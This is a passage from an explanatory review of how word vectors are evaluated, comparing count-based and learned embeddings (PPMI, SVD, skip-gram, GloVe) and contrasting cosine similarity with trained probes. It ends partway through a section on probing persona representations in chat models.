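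where #(*c*) is the count of *c*. This makes a rare context seem more common and therefore lowers its PMI with every word. In the Wikipedia example, the value for *strawberry* and *sugar* falls from 5.51 to 4.01, while *strawberry* and *pie* falls only from 4.10 to 3.37, because *pie* is more common than *sugar*. Smoothing therefore reduces PPMI's bias towards rare contexts. It was the only setting that Levy and colleagues recommended using in every case.

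Another setting, shifted PPMI, imitates skip-gram's optimum by subtracting log *k* from each PMI value before setting negative values to zero. With *k* = 5, the shift is 2.32 in base-2 logarithms. In the small example, this leaves *cherry* and *pie* with a value of 2.06, but the rows for *digital* and *information* become all zeros. Shifting often helped PPMI on similarity ratings but hurt it on analogies. It consistently hurt SVD, perhaps because a table with so many zeros is easiest to approximate with values close to zero.

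One can also add each word's context vector to its word vector, as GloVe does. The cosine of two words then depends both on whether they occur near each other and on whether they occur in similar contexts.

The last important setting applies only to SVD, which approximates the table by a product *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. Each row of *U* belongs to a word, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains a number for each direction, larger for directions that account for more of the table. The traditional word vectors are the rows of *U*Σ, which means that the strongest directions are also the longest. Levy and colleagues tried *U*Σᵖ with three values of *p*. These are the average scores on six similarity lists with all other settings switched off:

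| Window on each side | *p* = 1 (traditional) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.612 |
| 5 words | 0.534 | 0.612 | 0.616 |
| 10 words | 0.484 | 0.567 | 0.584 |

With a two-word window and the same plain settings, skip-gram averages 0.585, which is higher than SVD's average when *p* is 1 and lower when *p* is 0. Changing *p* only stretches or shrinks the directions, much like the scale factors that Carrington and colleagues applied to word2vec, so a linear probe can undo the change.

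### Scores with comparable settings

Levy and colleagues then tuned all four methods. They chose the settings on one half of each dataset, tested them on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged the two results. The table compares the tuned scores with those for plain settings, always with a two-word window. The similarity columns are averages over the six lists, and the analogy columns use 3CosMul:

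| Method | Similarity, plain | tuned | Google, plain | tuned | MSR, plain | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.553 | 0.611 | 0.650 | 0.677 | 0.439 | 0.535 |
| SVD | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.498 | 0.591 | 0.412 | 0.468 |
| Skip-gram | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.552 | 0.689 | 0.592 | 0.644 |
| GloVe | 0.532 | 0.573 | 0.465 | 0.666 | 0.576 | 0.591 |

After tuning, the best count-based and the best learned vectors are practically equal on similarity and close on the Google set. Comparing plain PPMI with tuned skip-gram could suggest otherwise, because plain PPMI trails by 0.077 on similarity. Tuned PPMI trails tuned skip-gram by only 0.019, and tuned SVD is slightly ahead of it.

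Levy and colleagues attribute Baroni and colleagues' result to an uneven comparison, in which the learned vectors used word2vec's recommended settings but the count-based vectors had neither smoothing nor shifting. They also say the traditional choice of *p* = 1 is a main reason for SVD's poor scores.

The value of *p* cannot explain the whole gap, because the best count-based vectors in that comparison were uncompressed PPMI vectors, which have no *p*. The other settings could plausibly explain the rest. On the half of WordSim-353 that contains related pairs, Baroni and colleagues found a gap of 11 points (59 to 70), and tuning raised PPMI's score on the same pairs by 16 points.

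Levy and colleagues also make a small mistake in writing as if the learned vectors had come from skip-gram, when Baroni and colleagues had used only CBOW. Levy and colleagues did test CBOW, in a comparison that gave all methods word2vec's recommended settings wherever they applied. It averaged 0.615 on the similarity lists, between PPMI (0.609) and SVD (0.629), so the mistake makes little difference. A more serious limitation is that they did not repeat the experiment on the original corpus, so their explanation rests on a similar experiment with different text.

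The claim that GloVe is better than skip-gram fared worse. In the tuned comparison, skip-gram's best scores were higher than GloVe's on every dataset except the Google set with 3CosAdd, where GloVe led by 70.2% to 69.4%. Levy and colleagues mention that they trained all methods on the same corpus, but Pennington and colleagues had also done that in their main comparison. The two papers agree quite well where their methods overlap. Pennington and colleagues used 3CosAdd and a ten-word window, the same combination that put GloVe ahead in Levy and colleagues' results.

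GloVe's original lead of 2.6 points may come from Pennington and colleagues' decision to add its context vectors to its word vectors. In the tests of Levy and colleagues, this addition raised GloVe's best score on the Google set by 3.3 points and lowered skip-gram's by 1.0. The amount of training also differed. GloVe went through its table of counts 100 times, while the word2vec program at the time could make only one pass through the text. Pennington and colleagues tried to compensate by varying the number of noise words, but acknowledged that a more thorough comparison would also have to vary word2vec's other settings.

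Pennington and colleagues report that 3CosMul did worse than the ordinary method in almost all their experiments, but Levy and colleagues found it better every time, and this contradiction remains unexplained.

### What remained of the learned vectors' advantage

Tuning did not close the gap on the MSR questions, where skip-gram scored 0.644, PPMI 0.535 and SVD 0.468. Levy and Goldberg had found a near-tie on the same questions a year earlier, but their PPMI table had separate columns for a context word's position, so *the* directly before a word and *the* directly after it counted as different contexts. Skip-gram did not have this information. Position is useful for recognising word forms, and Levy and colleagues, who left it out for all methods, suggest that it explains the earlier result.

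Levy and colleagues also suspect that learned vectors benefit from negative associations. Past-tense verbs very rarely follow *will* or *is*, for example, which helps to distinguish *walked* from *walk* and *walking*. PPMI discards this evidence when it sets negative values to zero, whereas skip-gram keeps at least some of it. They did not test this idea, and GloVe's result fits it only partly. GloVe ignores pairs that never occur together, yet it still scored 0.591 on the MSR questions. If negative associations are the reason learned vectors do well, those between words that occasionally occur together must be enough.

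Learned vectors were also more practical to train on large corpora. When Levy and colleagues moved to a corpus of 10.5 billion words, the count-based methods needed too much memory to run, while skip-gram took about half a day for each combination of settings. Skip-gram's scores rose to 0.758 on the Google set and 0.729 on the MSR set. These results are a good reason to use skip-gram, but they do not show that training by prediction captures more information from the same text. Later comparisons of dozens of static word-vector models have not found a general advantage for learned vectors either.

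### The score or the settings

In 2016, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze suggested that uninformative scores "may be the reason that contradictory results have been published". But Levy and colleagues had already resolved much of the contradiction in 2015 using the same kind of score.

Unequal settings better explain why the published scores conflicted. The similarity benchmarks and analogy questions are fixed, so two laboratories that test the same vectors with the same formula get the same score, even if that score is uninformative. The laboratories disagreed mainly because they had tested different vectors under the same names. For example, "PPMI" could refer to vectors computed with or without smoothing.

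But the settings do not explain everything. When Levy and Goldberg switched from 3CosAdd to 3CosMul, the ranking on the Google set reversed although the vectors had not changed. Similarly, the exponent *p* in SVD is formally a setting of the method, but it only changes how much each direction contributes to the cosine, and this was enough to move SVD from below skip-gram to above it. In both cases, the score changed while the information in the vectors stayed the same, which is the weakness that Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze describe.

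Their diagnosis also helps explain why the cause was hard to find. Scores of 62 and 75 on WordSim-353 don't show whether the weaker vectors lack some information or give it too little weight, so Levy and colleagues had to vary one setting after another to find out what mattered.

Replacing the benchmarks with probes would not have prevented the whole dispute. Smoothing, the choice of window and deleting common words all change the table the vectors come from, so they can change what a probe finds. Comparing tuned skip-gram vectors with plain PPMI vectors would be just as unfair with a probe as with WordSim-353.

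Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze provide a direct check of how much the method of testing matters when the count-based vectors have better settings. They smoothed their PPMI table and compressed it with *p* = 0.5. The task was to predict which of 102 types, such as politician or food, apply to a person, place or thing named in web text. One method copied the types of the nearest neighbour by cosine. The other was a trained classifier, a small neural network with one hidden layer. These are the scores for PPMI and skip-gram:

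| Test items | Method | PPMI | Skip-gram | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | nearest neighbour | 44.0 | 57.1 | 13.1 |
| All | classifier | 61.6 | 64.5 | 2.9 |
| More than 100 mentions | nearest neighbour | 63.8 | 71.5 | 7.7 |
| More than 100 mentions | classifier | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.7 |
| Fewer than 5 mentions | nearest neighbour | 28.5 | 34.0 | 5.5 |
| Fewer than 5 mentions | classifier | 43.0 | 49.8 | 6.8 |

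For frequently mentioned items, the nearest-neighbour method greatly exaggerates the disadvantage of the count-based vectors, and the classifier finds almost none. This supports the criticism of full-space scores. For rare items, on the other hand, the gap is no smaller with the classifier, so here the PPMI vectors probably do lack information that the skip-gram vectors contain. (Each method had only one combination of settings, so better tuning might still change the picture.)

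The classifier also changed the order of the learned vectors. Skip-gram was the best of the five learned sets by nearest neighbour but only third with the classifier. On this task, PPMI came last of the six sets under both methods, but how far behind it was depended on the method.

### Which part of the table word2vec keeps

The factorisation result left open which approximation word2vec finds when its vectors are too short to reproduce the whole PMI table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this question for a slightly simplified version of the algorithm.

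They replaced the loss with a polynomial that is close to it when the dot products are small, used the same vector for a word and for its role as a context, and chose weights that make all pairs count equally. With these changes, training amounts to the least-squares compression of a table with the entries

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together and *PᵢPⱼ* is the probability expected by chance. The numerator is the difference between the two, and the denominator is their average. If the actual probability is *r* times the chance probability, the entry is 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which always lies between −2 and 2. For the Wikipedia counts, using natural logarithms for PMI, this gives:

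| Pair | Actual / expected | PMI | PPMI | New table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry, sugar | 45.6 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 1.91 |
| cherry, pie | 20.8 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 1.82 |
| information, data | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cherry, computer | 0.01 | −4.64 | 0 | −1.96 |
| strawberry, data | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −2 |

The new table matches PMI when a pair occurs about as often as expected, but it limits extreme values. *Strawberry* and *sugar* now have almost the same value as *cherry* and *pie*, so rare contexts have less influence. The table also keeps negative associations, which PPMI sets to zero. This is consistent with the suspicion that negative associations help learned vectors with word forms, but does not prove it.

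Karkada and colleagues explain that compressing the PMI table by least squares works badly because the method uses too much of its capacity to fit the huge negative values of pairs that almost never occur together. They found that compressing PPMI instead still gives vectors that differ from word2vec's in character and performance. Their simplified model comes close to word2vec in both respects.

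In the solution to the simplified model, the length of each direction in the final vectors is proportional to the square root of its strength in the table, which corresponds to an exponent of *p* = 0.5. Levy and colleagues had found that this worked much better than the traditional *p* = 1 but had no theoretical reason for it. The solution shows why training would arrive at *p* = 0.5, but it does not explain why people's similarity ratings agree better with vectors scaled this way.

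During training, the vectors grow along one direction after another, starting with the strongest, until they have no dimensions left. Their squared length along a direction of strength λ in the table starts at a tiny value *s*² and takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²) units of time to reach full size. With *s*² = 0.0001, a direction of strength 10 needs about 1.2 units and one of strength 1 needs 9.2. On Wikipedia text, each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic.

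These formulas depend on the simplifications. Nobody has a formula for the best compression with word2vec's actual weights, and finding that compression is computationally hard in general. The case for applying the results to word2vec rests on how similar the trained vectors are.

Related work also traces the structure of learned vectors to the statistics of the text. Korchinski and colleagues point out that the regularities behind analogies already appear in the strongest directions of a table of co-occurrence ratios, before any vectors are trained. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on, and describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

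The theory also shows that if a facet's direction in the table is too weak for the vectors to retain, the information is lost and even a probe will not find it.

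## Tests that look for one property at a time

When a classifier fails to find a property in word vectors, either the vectors have lost the information or the text never contained it. It is hard to tell which with ordinary text, so Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze created small artificial languages in which they knew what contexts each word could appear in. They also tested vectors from real web text. Other researchers have built tests for single properties from annotated sentences and Wikipedia links.

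### Four artificial languages

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze set four criteria for a good representation. It should keep evidence from different contexts separate, work for rare words, cover every meaning of an ambiguous word, and represent a word's many facets accurately and consistently. For each criterion, they wrote a probabilistic grammar (a list of sentence patterns, each with a probability) and generated 100,000 three-word sentences from it. They trained vectors on the sentences, then fitted a linear classifier to some of the words and tested it on others.

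They compared six kinds of vectors. The count-based kind was an uncompressed PPMI table with separate columns for left and right neighbours. The learned kinds were skip-gram, CBOW and three methods that take word order into account: SSKIP (a version of skip-gram), CWIN (a version of CBOW) and LBL, which predicts a word from a weighted sum of its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier:

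| Difficulty | Training words | Test words | PPMI | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts that are easy to conflate | 8 | 4 | 50% | CBOW 50%, the others 100% |
| Rare words | 60 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Ambiguity, with the tested meaning in 35% of uses | 135 | 5 | 0% | better, and near 100% for skip-gram and CWIN |
| Many facets | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

### Contexts that differ only in combination

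In the first language, five *v* words occur in the contexts *a–b* and *b–a*. Five *w* words occur in those contexts and also in *a–a* and *b–b*. The classifier has to recognise the *w* words, which can stand between two identical neighbours.

Both groups have *a* on the left half of the time and *b* the other half, and the same is true on the right. PPMI counts the two sides separately and does not record which left neighbour goes with which right neighbour, so it gives both groups the same vectors apart from random variation. No classifier could use these vectors to distinguish the groups. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze found a similar case in Wikipedia text in which they had replaced every digit with 7. *Friday* was among the hundred nearest neighbours of *7*, partly because both often come before *falls*, as in "Friday falls on a public holiday" and, in wrestling, "2 out of 3 falls".

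They attribute PPMI's failure to adding up its counts before computing any vectors, whereas the learned methods process one context at a time. But CBOW also processes one context at a time and failed too, so the test does not separate count-based vectors from learned ones. They suspect that CBOW failed because it adds the neighbours' vectors, and the algebra supports this. If a word's score for a context is its dot product with that sum, its score for *a–b* is always the average of its scores for *a–a* and *b–b*. CBOW therefore cannot rate the mixed context as likely and both of the others as unlikely.

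But much the same argument applies to the methods that succeeded. LBL and CWIN also add a score for the left neighbour to a score for the right one, so the scores for *a–b* and *b–a* have the same total as those for *a–a* and *b–b*. The skip-gram objective depends only on how often each word occurs with each neighbour, which is the same for *v* and *w* words. None of these objectives seems to reward separating the two groups. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze suggest that the step-by-step updates separate them in skip-gram and SSKIP. The successes could also be due to chance, because there were only four test words and a guessing classifier would get all four right one time in sixteen.

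### Words that occur once

In the second language, frequent *v* words occur between an *a* word and a *b* word, and frequent *w* words occur between a *c* word and a *d* word. There are ten words of each kind. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze added twenty rare words that occur once each, ten in *a–b* contexts and ten in *c–d* contexts. They trained the classifier on the frequent words to identify words that can occur in *c–d* contexts. With PPMI, it classified all twenty rare words as unable to occur in *c–d* contexts, including the ten that do.

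Their explanation is that the PPMI vector of a rare word has only two nonzero entries, one for each neighbour. The learned methods can give *a₅* and *a₇* similar vectors because the two words occur in similar places. A rare word beside *a₅* then gets a vector like those of the frequent words that occur beside any *a* word.

However, the PPMI vectors do contain the information a classifier needs. Each frequent *w* word occurs with all the *c* and *d* words, so a classifier could give those columns a weight of 1 and the *a* and *b* columns a weight of −1. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze scaled the left and right halves of each vector to length 1, so a frequent *w* word has ten entries of about 0.32 in each half and a weighted sum of 6.3. A rare word has one entry of 1 in each half. Its weighted sum is 2 if it comes from a *c–d* context and −2 if it comes from an *a–b* context, so a threshold of zero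 would separate the rare words perfectly.

The training set also included the 40 context words, labelled as negative, whose totals would be 0. A threshold halfway between 0 and 6.3 would exclude every rare word, which is the result Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze reported. Their classifier may have learned different weights, but its failure does not show that the vectors lack the information.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of compression, because the count-based vectors were long and uncompressed while all the learned ones were short. Compressing the PPMI table might have revealed the similarity of *a₅* and *a₇* too. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze did compress the table to 100 dimensions for their experiment with web text.

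Compressed counts did better than skip-gram on another artificial language. Torabi Asr and Jones (2017), in *An Artificial Language Evaluation of Distributional Semantic Models*, generated sentences such as *man eat cookie* and *cat chase mouse*. They scored each model by the average cosine between words in the same semantic category minus the average between words in different categories. With 1,000 sentences, a compressed PMI table scored 0.828 and skip-gram 0.535. With 10,000, they scored 0.832 and 0.775. This measure uses the full space, so the result doesn't directly contradict the classifier results, but it shows that the choice of language and settings can favour either kind of vector.

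Uncompressed PPMI also did not do especially badly on rare words in a billion words of English web text. *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models* (Sahlgren and Lenci, 2016) used similarity ratings and synonym questions. On items whose words occur at most 728 times, CBOW averaged 27.1, PPMI 25.8 and skip-gram 18.8. Compressed PPMI scored 17.9, so compression does not reliably help with rare words. These are again point-based tests, and most of the words probably occurred far more than once.

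### Meanings of unequal frequency

In the third language, 50 *v* words occur only in *a–b* contexts and 45 *w* words only in *c–d* contexts. The five test words are ambiguous and occur in both. The classifier predicts whether a word can occur in a *c–d* context. For the ambiguous words, the share of such contexts is 2^−α. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze varied α from 1 to 2, which lowers the share from 50% to 25%, and ran 50 trials for each value.

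With equal shares, the classifier was close to 100% accurate on all six kinds of vectors. With PPMI, accuracy fell steeply between α = 1.4 (a share of 38%) and α = 1.5 (35%), and it was zero at α = 1.5 and above. CBOW was the least robust of the learned methods, followed by LBL and SSKIP. With skip-gram and CWIN, accuracy was still close to 100% at a share of 25%.

An accuracy of zero suggests that PPMI has lost the less frequent meaning, but the grammar's probabilities imply otherwise. At α = 1.5, any particular *c* word stands to the left of an ambiguous word 3.5% of the time. The average for all words with a left neighbour is 2.3%, so the PPMI entry is still positive. The classifier had seen only unambiguous words in training, so it had no examples of how to treat a mixture. All five test words contain nearly the same mixture, which means they cross its threshold at about the same point.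 (The correct answer was also yes for all five, so a classifier that always said yes would have had a perfect score.)

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze conclude that one vector can represent several meanings, but that this is harder when some meanings are more frequent than others. The results support that conclusion better than they support a ranking of the methods, because the ranking depends partly on each classifier's threshold.

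### Gender among other facets

The fourth language has ten nouns and ten adjectives, half masculine and half feminine. The word to the left of each one shows whether it is a noun or an adjective. The word to the right is equally likely to mark its gender or its inflection class, of which there are five. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze assigned the inflection classes at random in each of ten trials. They trained the classifier on the gender of the nouns and tested it on the adjectives, and it made no mistakes with any of the six kinds of vectors.

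They then tested the PPMI and LBL vectors for gender with cosine similarity and analogies. In the similarity test, an error means that a word's nearest neighbour has the other gender. In the analogy test, a program might subtract a masculine noun from a feminine one, add a masculine adjective, and look for a feminine adjective. These are the error rates:

| Vectors | Nearest neighbour | Analogy | Classifier |
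|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| LBL | 25% | 14% | 0% |

The nearest-neighbour errors follow almost entirely from the design of the language. The feminine marker comes after a feminine word half the time, four times as often as after the average word with a right neighbour, so its PMI is 2. The marker for an inflection class is rarer overall, and it comes after words of its class about ten times as often as after the average word, so its PMI is 3.3. Inflection class therefore accounts for about 73% of the squared length of the right half of the vector, and gender for 27%.

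As a result, an adjective with the same inflection class and the wrong gender is more similar than one with the right gender and a different class. The nearest neighbour has the wrong gender if at least one of the five adjectives of the other gender shares the word's class and none of the four remaining adjectives of its own gender does. The probability is

$$(1-0.8^5)\times 0.8^4\approx 0.275$$

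This is close to the reported 29% and 25%. The experiment shows that cosine similarity can miss a facet the vectors encode perfectly, but the size of the error does not carry over to real languages. If the only markers on the right had been for gender, the nearest neighbour would always have had the correct gender, apart from errors caused by noise.

The classifier also learned from ten labelled nouns, while nothing in the nearest-neighbour search specified gender. An analogy question indicates the facet, but its two nouns may also differ in inflection class, and this difference becomes part of the offset. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze give a real example. *London* is to *England* as *Ankara* is to *Turkey* if we mean the political capital, but London is also England's cultural capital, while Turkey's cultural capital is Istanbul.

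### Entity types in web text

The comparison of PPMI and skip-gram on 102 types came from a larger experiment with all six kinds of vectors. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze replaced each mention of a person, place or thing in about 6 million sentences with an identifier, so that each had its own vector. These are the scores of the neural classifier and the nearest-neighbour method:

| Vectors | All items, classifier | nearest neighbour | Over 100 mentions, classifier | nearest neighbour |
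|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSKIP | 66.2 | 52.8 | 73.9 | 68.5 |
| CWIN | 66.1 | 53.0 | 73.5 | 68.6 |
| Skip-gram | 64.5 | 57.1 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| LBL | 63.5 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 66.4 |
| CBOW | 63.0 | 53.5 | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| PPMI | 61.6 | 44.0 | 69.2 | 63.8 |

The classifier ranks SSKIP and CWIN first, while the nearest-neighbour method ranks skip-gram and CBOW first. The rank correlation between the two methods is 0.31 for all items, 0.03 for frequent ones and 0.75 for those with fewer than five mentions. With only six sets of vectors, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from zero, so even 0.75 could be chance. PPMI comes last under both methods, which raises the correlation. Among the five learned sets alone, the correlation is −0.2 for all items and −0.7 for frequent ones.

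The classifier does better with SSKIP and CWIN, and Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze infer that these vectors contain more accurate and consistent information. But the classifier's score is not a complete measure of what vectors contain. For frequent items with skip-gram vectors, the classifier scored 69.9, while copying the nearest neighbour's types scored 71.5, and the vectors must contain at least the information that this simpler method used.

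Choosing another classifier can also change the ranking. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating Word Embeddings in Multi-label Classification Using Fine-grained Name Typing*, predicted which of 50 types a name can refer to. *Washington*, for instance, can be a city, a state or a president. They trained on 50,000 names and tested on 30,000. These are the F1 scores:

| Vectors | Linear classifier | Neural classifier |
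|---|---|---|
| SSKIP | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| CWIN | 49.8 | 54.2 |
| Skip-gram | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| CBOW | 47.8 | 54.6 |

With the neural classifier, CBOW moves from last place to first, presumably because this classifier can use information that the CBOW vectors hold in nonlinear form. The methods that track word order therefore no longer have a clear advantage, although they did best with the neural classifier in the 2016 experiment.

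A study that used no classifier also supports the central claim about cosine similarity. In *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018) stretched or shrank the directions of trained word vectors according to each direction's strength. They multiplied *X*, the matrix with one row per word, by *QΛ*^α, where *XᵀX* = *QΛQᵀ*. *Q* only rotates the vectors, and the diagonal matrix *Λ* contains the strengths of the directions. A negative α shrinks the strong directions relative to the weak ones, and α = 0 leaves all similarities unchanged. This α is unrelated to the one in the ambiguity test.

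With the best value of α, GloVe's score on SimLex-999 rose from 40.7 to 51.5, while the score of fastText, a version of skip-gram that also uses parts of words, rose only from 50.5 to 51.6. FastText's original lead of almost ten points had come from how the directions were weighted. Artetxe and colleagues chose α on the test data, but tuning one number risks much less overfitting than tuning the 300 scale factors in the word2vec experiment.

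They also found that the best α for GloVe was −0.85 on analogies about meaning and −0.10 on analogies about word forms, so no single set of cosines reflects both kinds of information equally well. A program that learns its own weights is less sensitive to the choice of α. When they set α to 0.5, the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell by 18.2 points for averaged GloVe vectors, but by only 3.7 points for a neural network that used the same vectors as input.

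### Matching dimensions to word categories

One can also check whether the dimensions of the vectors match known properties, without training a classifier. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) did this with a test called QVEC, described in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*. They used SemCor, a collection of text in which annotators have marked the sense of each word, to make a table of 4,199 nouns and verbs and 41 broad categories. *Fish*, for example, has 0.68 for animal and 0.16 for food, because 68% of its uses refer to an animal and 16% to food.

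QVEC pairs each dimension of the word vectors with the category it correlates with most. If **x**ᵢ contains the values of dimension *i* for all the words, **s**ⱼ contains their values for category *j*, and *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the score is in effect

$$\mathrm{QVEC}=\sum_i\max_j r(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)$$

Several dimensions can match the same category. Dimensions that match nothing hardly affect the score, because Tsvetkov and colleagues consider missing information worse than useless extra dimensions. The matching also suggests a label for each dimension. One dimension that QVEC matched with body parts had *amputated*, *sprained* and *palsy* among its top words, although its correlation with the category was only 0.26.

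A year later, Tsvetkov and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses. The score tends to rise with the number of dimensions, so it can only compare vectors that have the same number. It also changes when the vectors are rotated, even though rotation affects neither their cosines nor what a linear classifier can read from them. Suppose one dimension corresponds exactly to animals and another exactly to food, and the two categories are uncorrelated. The score is 2, but after a 45-degree rotation, each dimension has a correlation of 0.71 with its best category, and the score falls to 1.41.

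QVEC-CCA solves both problems with canonical correlation analysis, which searches for a weighted sum of the dimensions and a weighted sum of the categories that correlate as highly as possible:

$$\text{QVEC-CCA}=\max_{\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}}\,r(X^{\top}\mathbf{v},\,S^{\top}\mathbf{w})$$

Here *X* contains the word vectors and *S* contains the category values, each with one column per word. In the example above, the score is 1 both before and after the rotation.

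Across the same 21 sets of word vectors as the similarity benchmarks, QVEC-CCA had a correlation of 0.93 with results on sentiment analysis, 0.77 with sorting texts by topic and 0.73 with recognising metaphors. All three correlations were higher than those of MEN, the best of those benchmarks, though only slightly for topics. QVEC-CCA's correlations were lower on grammatical tasks, even when the table also included parts of speech: 0.63 for parsing, slightly below that of WordSim-353, and 0.23 for labelling parts of speech. The 21 sets came from only 11 methods, because Tsvetkov and colleagues trained five of the methods three times each.

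QVEC-CCA seems useful for predicting performance in some applications, but it is a poor replacement for a classifier that tests a single facet. Its score is only the highest correlation found, so vectors that encode animals perfectly and no other category would still score 1. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze object to the 2015 version because a correlation does not directly measure how accurately and completely an application can extract a piece of information.

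### Grammar in seven languages

Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015), published the year before Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze's paper, used linear classifiers on real text to predict up to seven grammatical features from a single word's vector. The features were gender, case, number, tense, the word's part of speech, the part of speech of the word it depends on, and its grammatical relation to that word. The data covered Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish.

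Köhn compared the results with two reference points. The lower one always predicts the most common answer. The upper one gives each word its most common answer in the training data, which can still be wrong because the classifier sees no context and a word like *put* may be present or past tense. These reference points make the scores easier to interpret, since 80% accuracy means little if the most common answer is right 75% of the time.

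The best vectors came close to the upper reference point for all seven features. With 200 dimensions, skip-gram averaged 80.7% and CBOW 80.4%, while GloVe averaged about 70%. A version of skip-gram that uses grammatically related words as contexts, instead of nearby ones, scored highest, at 82.4%, but its training data included the output of a parser, which gave it an advantage in predicting grammar.

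Köhn's linear classifier predicted part of speech from skip-gram vectors with 94.4% accuracy whether the context window was small or large, so the larger window had not removed the information. In a 2014 study, accuracy had dropped from 85.8% with a small window to 81.1% with a large one, but that study grouped the vectors into clusters and assigned a part of speech to each cluster. Köhn suspects that the clustering lost some of the information.

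Köhn's test is easier than Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze's in one respect. It creates an example from every word in a text, so many test words also occur in the training data, and a classifier can do well partly by learning about individual common words.

In *Evaluating Embeddings using Syntax-based Classification Tasks as a Proxy for Parser Performance*, Köhn (2016) tested whether the classifier results predict parsing accuracy by giving three kinds of ten-dimensional vectors to a parser for Basque, German, Hungarian and Swedish. When the parser had no other grammatical information, its average accuracy was 82.9% with the vectors from grammatical contexts, 80.3% with GloVe, 80.0% with CBOW and 78.4% without any vectors. The vectors from grammatical contexts had also scored highest on the classifier test, but there CBOW had scored higher than GloVe. Köhn called the findings "inconclusive overall",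 which seems right with only three kinds of vectors.

### Semantic classes in Wikipedia

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze had planned to check their artificial results on natural text. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, did this for word meanings, using the links in Wikipedia articles. If *apple* sometimes links to the fruit and sometimes to the company, it belongs to the classes food and organization. With 34 such classes, they built training and test sets of 44,250 words each, half of which belong to more than one class. For skip-gram, the F1 scores for predicting the classes were as follows, next to the score on WordSim-353:

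| Dimensions | Linear classifier | Neural classifier | Nearest neighbours | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.738 | 0.585 |
| 200 | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.734 | 0.595 |
| 300 | 0.745 | 0.787 | 0.730 | 0.626 |
| 400 | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.727 | 0.633 |

More dimensions help the classifiers but slightly hurt the nearest-neighbour method. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues explain that longer vectors have room for peculiarities of individual words, which influence the cosines. The WordSim-353 score also comes from cosines, but it rises with more dimensions. They suggest that similarity benchmarks mostly test a word's main meaning, whereas their own test covers all its meanings.

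The neural classifier did better than the linear one throughout, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are insufficient for this purpose. The assumption behind the 2016 tests, that facets occupy linear subspaces, is evidently not exact. But it is a fair approximation here, since the linear classifier scores within about 0.05 of the neural one, while random guessing scores only 0.273.

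Rare meanings were the main difficulty. With 400-dimensional SSKIP vectors, the share of classes the neural classifier recognised dropped sharply when a class accounted for less than about 30% of a word's uses. In the artificial language, skip-gram was still close to perfect at 25%, so natural text seems somewhat harder.

To find the cause, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a separate vector for each meaning of a word and summed them in two ways. With 400-dimensional skip-gram vectors, the neural classifier scored 0.834 when every meaning had equal weight, compared with 0.786 for ordinary word vectors. The score fell to 0.753 when they weighted each meaning in proportion to its frequency. One vector can therefore hold several meanings quite well, and rare meanings are hard to find mostly because they have too little weight.

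The order was reversed in an application that identified the type of a person, place or thing mentioned in a sentence. With SSKIP vectors, the frequency-weighted sums scored 65.4, ordinary vectors 64.6 and equally weighted sums 61.6. In "the U.S. Attorney's Office announced Friday", the equally weighted vector led the program to label *Friday* as a location, because there is also a Friday Mountain.

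## When a classifier finds what cosine similarity misses in language models

If cosine similarity does not reflect a property, the vectors may contain the property but give it too little weight, or they may barely contain it. Testing the same vectors with both cosine similarity and a trained classifier helps tell which. Several groups did this with language models in 2025 and 2026, and the classifier did far better than cosine similarity for some properties and barely better for others.

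### Thirty personas in three chat models

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between classifier and cosine similarity results for personas, the characters that chat models are instructed to play. They wrote 30 personas that differ in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B) each played every persona in 20 conversations of 15 replies. Just before the model began a reply, the researchers recorded its 4,096-dimensional vector for the last position of the input.

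Both methods had to identify which of 30 personas the model was playing, given a single vector. The linear probe, a logistic regression, gave the vector a score for each persona. The cosine test found the ten most similar training vectors and chose the persona most common among them, giving closer vectors more weight. Both methods used the same labelled examples, but only the probe learned which directions to use. No conversation supplied both training and test vectors.

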